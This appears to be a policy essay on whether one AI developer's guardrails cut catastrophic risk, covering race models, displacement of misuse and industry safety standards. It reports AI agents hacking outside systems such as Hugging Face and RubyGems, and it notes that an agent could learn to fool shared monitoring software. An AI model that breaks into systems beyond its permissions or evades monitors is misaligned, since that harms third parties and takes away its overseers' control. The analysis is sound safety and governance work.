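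The gardener's case also supports having a common standard, because people can't blame someone for leaving out a guardrail unless they know what that person was supposed to do. Without a standard, a developer who skips a test can say that the test was never part of the job. Anyone who wants to hold careless developers responsible should therefore want the standard written down before a disaster.

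Blaming individuals can make regulation less likely. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) discuss people who blame users for harms that companies could have prevented. They quote Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI wants to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". They argue that public debate can cover only so much at once, so arguments about personal virtue displace arguments about rules. Their evidence comes mainly from debates about climate change, and they accept that some users do deserve blame. The omission argument blames a rogue developer instead of a user, but it could have the same effect, because people focused on finding someone to blame may never ask why releasing the model was legal.

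#### "If I don't, someone else will"

A careful developer who doubts that its guardrails matter relies on an old argument, that someone else would do the harm anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says that someone else would do the work if he turned it down. Glover noted that most people are unlikely to take this excuse very seriously, but that anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

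Glover treated it as one of several arguments that a single person's choice makes no difference, and he had a good answer to a closely related one. Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), call it the case of the baked bean bandits. A hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes a whole plate, each has clearly robbed somebody, so they agree that every bandit will take one bean from every plate. The villagers still go hungry, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover's solution, the principle of divisibility, holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm instead of none.

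Developers can spread risk as the bandits in Glover's example spread their theft. Suppose a hundred releases of open-weight models each add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. Together they add five points, though no single release looks alarming. By Glover's principle, each developer is responsible for the 0.05 points it adds, or 500 expected deaths.

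This answer doesn't refute the weapons scientist's excuse, which is that the total would be the same without him, not that his contribution is small. But if that excuse works, careless developers can use it too. If a careful company's restraint is pointless because someone else will release the dangerous model anyway, any one careless company can say that its own release changed nothing. The practical version of the omission argument therefore makes it hard to maintain the causal version, that whoever left out the guardrails is the real cause of the catastrophe.

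A defender can answer that people may be to blame for harm that would have happened without them. Two assassins who each fire a fatal shot at the same moment are both murderers, even though either shot alone would have killed the victim. This is a good answer about blame, but stopping only one assassin would not have saved the victim. If careless developers are equally replaceable, preventing the catastrophe would require stopping all of them, as a rule that binds the whole industry tries to do.

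The scientist's excuse also depends on the prediction that a replacement would do the job just as well. He has a strong motive to believe this and may never have checked it. The replacement might be slower or less skilled, or might refuse the job after hearing why he turned it down.

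## Whether one developer's guardrails reduce harm or only move it

The excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway is much more plausible for misuse than for misalignment. A terrorist whom one chatbot refuses can try another. But when a company stops its own agents from attacking other firms, no rival's agents carry out the same attacks instead. The practical version of the omission argument says that one developer's guardrails affect only who gets the blame, so it needs to be tested separately for misuse and misalignment.

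### Why failures of developers' own models add up

Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through a misaligned model within ten years. These numbers are invented, as are those in all the calculations that follow. If the failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure makes the others' no more or less likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

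1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is each developer's chance of failure and Π means multiplying the terms together. The chance that none of the three fails is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, which leaves a total risk of 5.9%. If one developer improves its guardrails and gets its own risk down to 0.5%, the total falls to 4.4%. If all three do so, it falls to 1.5%.

One careful developer therefore removes about a quarter of the total risk without anyone else's cooperation, so the practical version is false in this case. The other two developers still contribute about four percentage points of risk, which the careful one cannot reduce by changing its own model.

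Customers can undo some of the benefit. If the careful developer's agents are slower or refuse more often, businesses may switch to its rivals, which then run more agents and have more chances to fail. If this raises each rival's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total risk is 5.4% and most of the improvement is lost. All of it is lost if each rival's risk rises to about 2.7%.

### What changes if the models fail together

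Developers' failures may not be independent, because developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, and some train on one another's outputs. The table compares independent failures with two other cases. In the middle column, half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw that makes all three models fail at once. In the last column, the models always fail together.

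| Each developer's risk | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | Models always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at 2% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| One at 0.5%, two at 2% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All three at 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

When the models' failures coincide more often, the total risk is lower, but one developer can do less to reduce it alone. In the last column, its better guardrails don't reduce the risk at all, because the other two models still fail in the same 2% of cases. The table also doesn't account for how bad each catastrophe is. Three simultaneous failures could be much worse than one, partly because nobody would have a working system to defend with.

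There is plenty of evidence that developers have similar problems. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, of a Claude model breaking into a real system, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, thinks the company avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

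But developers can face similar problems without failing at the same time. Perhaps alignment is either hard, in which case each developer has a 4% chance of failure, or easy, in which case none will fail. If the two are equally likely, each developer's overall risk is again 2%. The total risk is 5.8%, and it falls to 4.4% if one developer cuts its risk by three-quarters, almost exactly as with independent failures. The incidents so far look more like this case. They suggest that alignment is hard for everyone, which is a reason for each developer to work on it, but they don't show that one event would make every company's models fail at once.

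A safety measure shared by several developers can make their systems fail at the same time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) warns that well-intentioned safety measures can cause accidents by making a system more complex, or more centralised and therefore brittle. If every company relied on the same monitoring software, for example, an agent that learned to fool it at one company could fool it at all of them. But when developers share a flaw, one developer's published fix can protect everyone.

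### Why misuse can move

An attacker needs only one model that will help, and will choose the most useful one available. Suppose 100 groups attempt a deadly attack. Each has a 10% chance of success with model A, 6% with model B, 4% with the weaker model C, and 1% without AI.

| Models that refuse | Best remaining option | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |
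| A | B | 6 |
| A and B | C | 4 |
| A, B and C | No AI | 1 |

If only B refuses, its guardrails prevent nothing, because nobody was going to use B. If only A refuses, it prevents four attacks, fewer than the nine that A's developer might count by comparing A with no AI at all. If B catches up with A, neither developer can prevent anything alone, but together they can prevent six attacks. If C is an open-weight model, the result in the last row may be impossible to achieve, because attackers can remove C's refusals.

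These figures assume that everyone who gets a refusal moves to the next-best model. Some people won't know about it, trust it or be able to run it. If 30 of the 100 groups go ahead without AI when A refuses, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 4.5 instead of 6. Even if the next-best model were as good as A, A's guardrails would reduce the number from 10 to 7.3, because those 30 groups would still go ahead without AI.

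Time matters as well. Because open-weight models catch up within months, A's guardrails may only delay an attacker who is willing to wait.

Real guardrails also fail some of the time, which makes misuse look a little more like misalignment. Suppose an attacker tries three equally useful models, each with a 10% chance of complying. The chance that at least one complies is 27%. If one developer lowers its model's chance to 1%, the total falls to about 20%, but only because its rivals have guardrails too. If a single jailbreak works on all three models or none, the attacker's chance stays at 10% however much one developer improves its guardrails. If one of the three models has no guardrails, the attacker always gets help.

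### What blocked users do next

Evidence on what people do after a refusal is scarce because a company usually can't see what users do once they leave, but OpenAI identified one who came back. CNA's *Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan influence op* describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints about her position on immigration. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to edit a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's help.

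This is a clear example of displacement, but it involved someone with unusually good alternatives. The wider programme had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models. It also achieved little. According to the user's own records, fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts got more than 300 shares or comments. Nobody knows whether ChatGPT would have made the posts more persuasive. The refusal had one other benefit. When the user returned, they gave OpenAI details of the campaign, which it then published.

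In Anthropic's bird flu case, the researcher's work moved only to weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. But in a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei says competitors win customers by advertising their models as more permissive about biology. Most of those customers are presumably ordinary biologists, but the same advertisements could also attract a malicious user.

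Criminologists have studied displacement for much longer, because critics of locks, cameras and street lighting have long said that burglars would go elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. They found signs of displacement in 26% of 574 observations, while in 27% crime also fell in places or forms that the measure didn't target. Where crime moved, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction.

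Even small obstacles can put off people who act on impulse. In 1980 West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, so a thief without a helmet risked being stopped straight away. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) reports that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only a few thousand.

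These findings make complete displacement unlikely for casual misuse, such as a teenager asking how to build a bomb after an argument. They are a much weaker guide to catastrophes, because switching chatbots takes a minute and no special equipment, and somebody who spends years preparing a biological weapon isn't acting on impulse. Most attackers capable of mass killing would probably keep looking after a refusal, and would be limited by the quality of the next model they found.

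### Whether guardrails could make the eventual disaster worse

A guardrail might do more damage than it prevents. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a May 2024 paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that safety measures could delay failure until AI is powerful enough to make it far worse. The subtitle refers to the paper's opening example, in which a rock climber is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she may die in a fall from higher up instead of breaking a few bones.

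For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

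If the argument's premises were all true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors treat this as a puzzle and invite readers to work out which premise to reject. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aeroplanes, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time.

Recent events partly support two of the premises. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents, no more misaligned than those that attacked Hugging Face, could have done catastrophic damage, which fits the second premise. Guardrails can also help put more powerful models into wide use, as the third premise requires. Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos-class models from general release until it had better safeguards against hacking.

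#### Denying that failure is certain

Optimists reject the first premise. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that making disasters rarer is not enough, because a rarer disaster comes later and is worse. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles. First, every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection because it demands ever more precision, while causing damage requires none. Third, even if safety roughly keeps pace with danger, danger will sometimes exceed it, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

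The formula for combining risk across developers also works across years. If the chance of failure stays at 2% a year, failure is 87% likely within a century and eventually certain. But if the chance starts at 2% and halves every year, the risk for all time is only about 4%. The first premise therefore assumes that safety will not improve fast enough. Because people are fallible, the annual risk might never drop below, say, 0.1%. Failure would still be certain eventually, but the chance of it within a century would be about 10%. It seems strange to refuse safety now because of a disaster that may be a thousand years away.

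#### Limiting the damage

Others accept that a failure will come but want to make it less harmful, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that damage is hard to undo, and that measures to limit it can also delay failure. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab on the way down, so she might fall from higher up and still be hurt less. Many guardrails resemble these handles. For example, an agent with few permissions is less likely to start an attack and can do less damage if it does.

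#### Looking beyond the first failure

The third premise concerns only the first failure, but what matters is the total harm. Cappelen and his co-authors give an example of this problem themselves. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first attack is the one on the town, which is fifteen times deadlier. Anyone who can save the village obviously still should, because fewer people die in total.

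They reply that AI may be different, because a smaller, early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that people and institutions will probably learn from failures too slowly to keep up with AI. And if the survivors respond with more safety measures, then by their argument those measures would let AI become more powerful before it fails, making the next disaster worse. An early disaster helps only if it makes people stop building more powerful AI, or at least do so much more slowly.

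The attack on Hugging Face is a small test of whether that happens. The companies have kept building more powerful models since. But the attack, which killed nobody, led Anthropic to search its records and was one of two reasons Amodei gave for slowing AI development. So people can learn something from a failure that causes far fewer than 10,000 deaths, and developers can look for such failures by testing models without their usual guardrails in a sealed environment. A developer that followed the argument to its conclusion would instead leave guardrails off its public models, hoping that a disaster killing tens of thousands would frighten everyone else into stopping.

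### Whether careful developers should stay at the frontier

Anthropic justifies its existence with a different claim about what others would do. Since its early years it has held that leading on safety requires building some of the most advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Amodei argues that if careful people refused to build AI, they would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

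Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he also asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He thinks this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

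Whether a careful company reduces the total risk depends on what its presence changes. The three developers with a 2% risk each have a total risk of 5.9%. If a company with a 0.5% risk replaces one of them, the total falls to 4.4%, but if it joins them as a fourth, the total rises to 6.4%. To offset that increase, it would have to bring each rival's risk down to about 1.8%, which doesn't sound difficult. If its presence instead speeds up the race and raises each rival's risk to 2.5%, the total becomes 7.8%.

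The argument that others would build dangerous AI anyway is not enough to justify building it. Other companies' models can fail whether or not Anthropic builds one, and Anthropic's model would be another that can fail. Amodei's justification also depends on Anthropic replacing a worse company or improving the others.

There is some evidence that one developer's guardrails influence other developers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that in 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Eleven others have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. But a company can publish a framework without making its models much safer, and weaker rules can spread in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. In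 its revised policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Amodei's best example of restraint that hurt Anthropic is its decision to withhold the Mythos-class models from February to June 2026, which he says probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. This was better than releasing them immediately, but it was no better at preventing misuse than never building them, because attackers can't misuse models that don't exist. The benefit came from letting defenders prepare for similar models from other developers, and it exists only if those developers would have built them anyway.

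#### The case against staying

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and first author of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, rejects the argument that careful people must build advanced AI first in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He observes that each American company believes it must beat the others because only it will use AI morally, and they cannot all be right. He thinks that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely, and that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough.

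Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, makes a similar criticism. In Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he says people at the company understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly. He calls the race a "hubristic gamble" and thinks rushing to solve alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

The companies also give one another reasons to continue. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said OpenAI pursues AI that can improve itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. If Anthropic is part of the reason OpenAI has to move so fast, Anthropic can't treat OpenAI's speed as fixed. The newsletter also disputes the argument about China, on the grounds that Chinese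 developers often copy American models through distillation, so a slowdown in the United States would probably slow them too. That is plausible for developers who follow the leaders, but a slowdown would not hold back an equally capable rival in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, made their large jumps in hacking ability in the same month.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* of 18 November 2026, published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Signatories include David Krueger and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. Some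 signatories want AI development to stop, while others want it to go faster.

The critics point to the abandoned commitment to pause and to Anthropic's share filing. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the filing describes a "virtuous cycle", in which each Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the state passed. Both accounts could be true, since a company can support one bill and resist another.

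Even if Anthropic is reckless, the world would not necessarily be safer without it. As Mowshowitz puts it, a company can "both be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". But the charge about self-improving AI does weaken Amodei's case, because a lead in that area is the most likely to speed up every developer. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is calling for a slowdown while his own company is winning the race. Amodei now wants laws that limit the speed of self-improvement, but he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

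Individual employees face the same question on a smaller scale. Bengio grants that people inside the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but asks those who put safety first to leave. Benton left to evaluate companies' models at METR. If a company replaces such people with others who care less about safety, its models become more dangerous, and if failures at different companies are independent, almost all of that extra danger adds to the total. Leaving makes sense for someone whose work outside would reduce risk more than their replacement would increase it. That is more plausible for a researcher with an evaluation job waiting than for one who would simply quit.

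## What industry-wide standards can and cannot do

A company can leave out a guardrail without wanting anyone hurt, because it pays the full cost of the guardrail and receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a measure would cost a company $100 million a year in slower products and lost customers, and would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points. That would prevent 100 deaths a year on average, worth about $1 billion at the regulators' figure of $10 million per death. But if the company is worth $850 billion and a catastrophe would bankrupt it, the measure would save the company only $85 million a year on average. The company would lose money by adopting a guardrail whose benefit to the public is ten times what the guardrail costs.

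Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Governments often deal with such harm by requiring everyone to take the same precautions, as they do with factory smoke. Competition strengthens the case for doing this with AI, because a developer that slows down for safety may lose its lead to one that doesn't.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how far a race would push developers to cut their precautions. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

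c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and only its AI affects the outcome. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, that seldom changes who wins, but if µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can win by being reckless enough.

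Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose every team has the same safety level s, and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε.

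- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which equals se, so the team gains εse/µ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε whenever it wins. With n equal teams that happens 1/n of the time, so the team loses ε/n.

Teams keep cutting their precautions while the gain is larger than the loss, and stop where the two are equal:

s = µ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

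With five teams, full enmity and µ = 2, every team settles on a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If one team alone switches to total safety, its chance of winning falls from 20% to about 3%, and the chance of disaster falls only to 58%. If all five switch, each still has a 20% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Each team is then two and a half times better off by its own measure. A binding rule would therefore give every team an outcome that it prefers but cannot reach alone.

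In the second version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams can take precautions, while weak ones take risks. In the third, every team's capability is public. The strongest team always wins, but it has to take enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by taking more. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 at full enmity gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity halves, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

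The table shows the overall chance of disaster that their formulas give when µ = 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except that they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

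Complete ignorance is the safest condition in the model, because a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to take risks. This complicates the case for companies publishing more, but the result is about capabilities. A standard depends mainly on companies disclosing their precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach an agreement.

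The model is more useful for explaining the incentive than for predicting the risk. Real developers release similar AI systems within weeks of one another, and any of them can fail, so one company's caution can remove more risk than it does in the model. The model also leaves out misuse and assumes that every precaution slows a team down. Some precautions help a company commercially, since customers don't want an agent that deletes their files.

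### Clauses that let companies relax their safeguards

Companies have made allowances for competition in their own safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause still attracted criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. One careless developer could give others a reason to do less, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met its conditions.

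According to GovAI, Anthropic broadened the clause that lets it loosen its restrictions with each major version of its policy. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor threatening to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

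The February 2026 version, which dropped the commitment to pause, also reversed the default for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and adds the stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This is close to the model's prediction that, when everyone in a race knows who is ahead, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

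Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the industry list is much more demanding. Once AI can greatly speed up AI research, that list calls for security against thieves backed by leading states and for controls that stop insiders, including the chief executive, from getting round the rules on how staff may use the company's models. Few other proposals deal so directly with misuse by the people who run an AI company, but Anthropic does not commit to following the industry list on its own. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

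GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but came to see more merit in it. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it. The company also kept its existing protections and promised a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. That promise is the reverse of a relaxation clause, because a rival's improvement can raise Anthropic's standard. The reviewers still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

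Companies do sometimes slow down out of caution, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next major model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. But both companies are at or near the front of the field, where a delay is easiest to survive. OpenAI also complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

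American competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. If the court found that the deal had no other purpose, even a compelling safety reason would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly and each set its own timetable, but they would still be racing each other. A coordinated slowdown therefore probably needs government approval or a law that requires it.

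### What the main standards require

Six approaches to a common standard were in force or under discussion in early December 2026.

| Standard | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | Which harm it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies, by promise only | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses | Failure of a developer's own model; misuse of a guarded model |
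| EU AI Act | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | Assessing and reducing serious risks | The European Commission | Both of the above, and some harm from foreign developers' models |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the most advanced models | Publishing safety procedures and reporting serious incidents | State officials, who rely largely on company reports | Failure of a developer's own model and misuse, through disclosure |
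| Amodei's proposals | American frontier developers first, other countries later | Testing, resident evaluators and limits on speed | Government agencies or licensed testers | Failure of a developer's own model; misuse; some harm from foreign models, through export controls |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Every frontier developer, if adopted | Proof of adequate safeguards before passing each limit | Undecided | Mainly failure of a developer's own model |
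| Britain's proposed compact | Governments that sign | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | Undecided | Potentially all of them |

#### The White House accord

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. Under the accord, the six companies must monitor their models during training and after release, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links that last commitment to the hacking incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies are to hire their auditors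 by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

The accord's main strength is that it applies during training, when a model can already do harm. Its weakness is that a company could satisfy it with a lenient auditor and easy tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. It also creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". Several companies at the White House meeting, including Microsoft, did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

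A public promise may still have some legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks its word. It also supports letting companies choose their auditors, since government licensing can make rules rigid. But punishing only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise little, and it does not apply to a developer that promised nothing.

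The accord also resembles the omission argument in making every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company can fully meet that responsibility while a rival that never signed releases a dangerous model.

#### State and European law

The American state laws bind companies whether or not they agree, but mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in 2027, according to Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security*. SB 53 requires yearly risk assessments, a safety framework and reports of security incidents, according to Mondaq's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework*. The same article describes a federal push to replace such laws with a "minimally burdensome"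 national standard, so they may not last.

Anthropic supported these laws and a similar one in Illinois. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could have produced a lot of paperwork and missed the worst risks. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. Disclosure helps other people find problems, but a company can report a danger accurately and still release the model.

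The European Commission can do more. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that it can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in sales, 3% is $900 million, enough to change the calculation at the start of this section. However, the same outlet reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers a company's internal testing, which is what OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

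Such rules can also lead companies to comply on paper without becoming safer. OpenAI has one document for regulators and another that governs its own decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the internal document may go beyond the law and define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has separate documents, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as evidence that companies will submit one thing for the law and use another "for real". He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

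Separate documents do not prove bad faith, since a company that exceeds the legal minimum needs somewhere to write down what else it does. Mowshowitz's worry about gaming is more serious. Regulators can reduce the problem by examining models and monitoring systems directly, because an inspector learns more from trying to get a forbidden request past a company's classifier than from reading a description of it.

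#### Amodei's steps

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps towards slower and safer development. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

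In November he turned the programme into principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. A government agency or licensed tester would examine the model, and officials could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares this to how aviation regulators approve aircraft, and would let officials block releases only over four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

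He also wants a delay of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. This would give people time to find a flaw before the model passes it on. Anthropic's own voluntary delay is 14 days. The gap is a fair measure of how much extra caution one leading company thinks is impractical without a law.

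These proposals address more of a developer's own failures than the others do, because they cover models the public never sees. The resident evaluators are the most important part, since companies' reports are hard to check without them. But Mowshowitz says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could require both access and confidentiality, as bank supervision does.

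#### OpenAI's limits and Britain's compact

OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The company wants these limits because it thinks even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

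The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

Such a measure works as a legal threshold only if outsiders can check it. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology news site InfoCom, reports that nobody outside OpenAI can verify its published figures. The company's chief scientist concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. So far, OpenAI's proposal describes what a standard might measure but leaves open who would enforce the limits.

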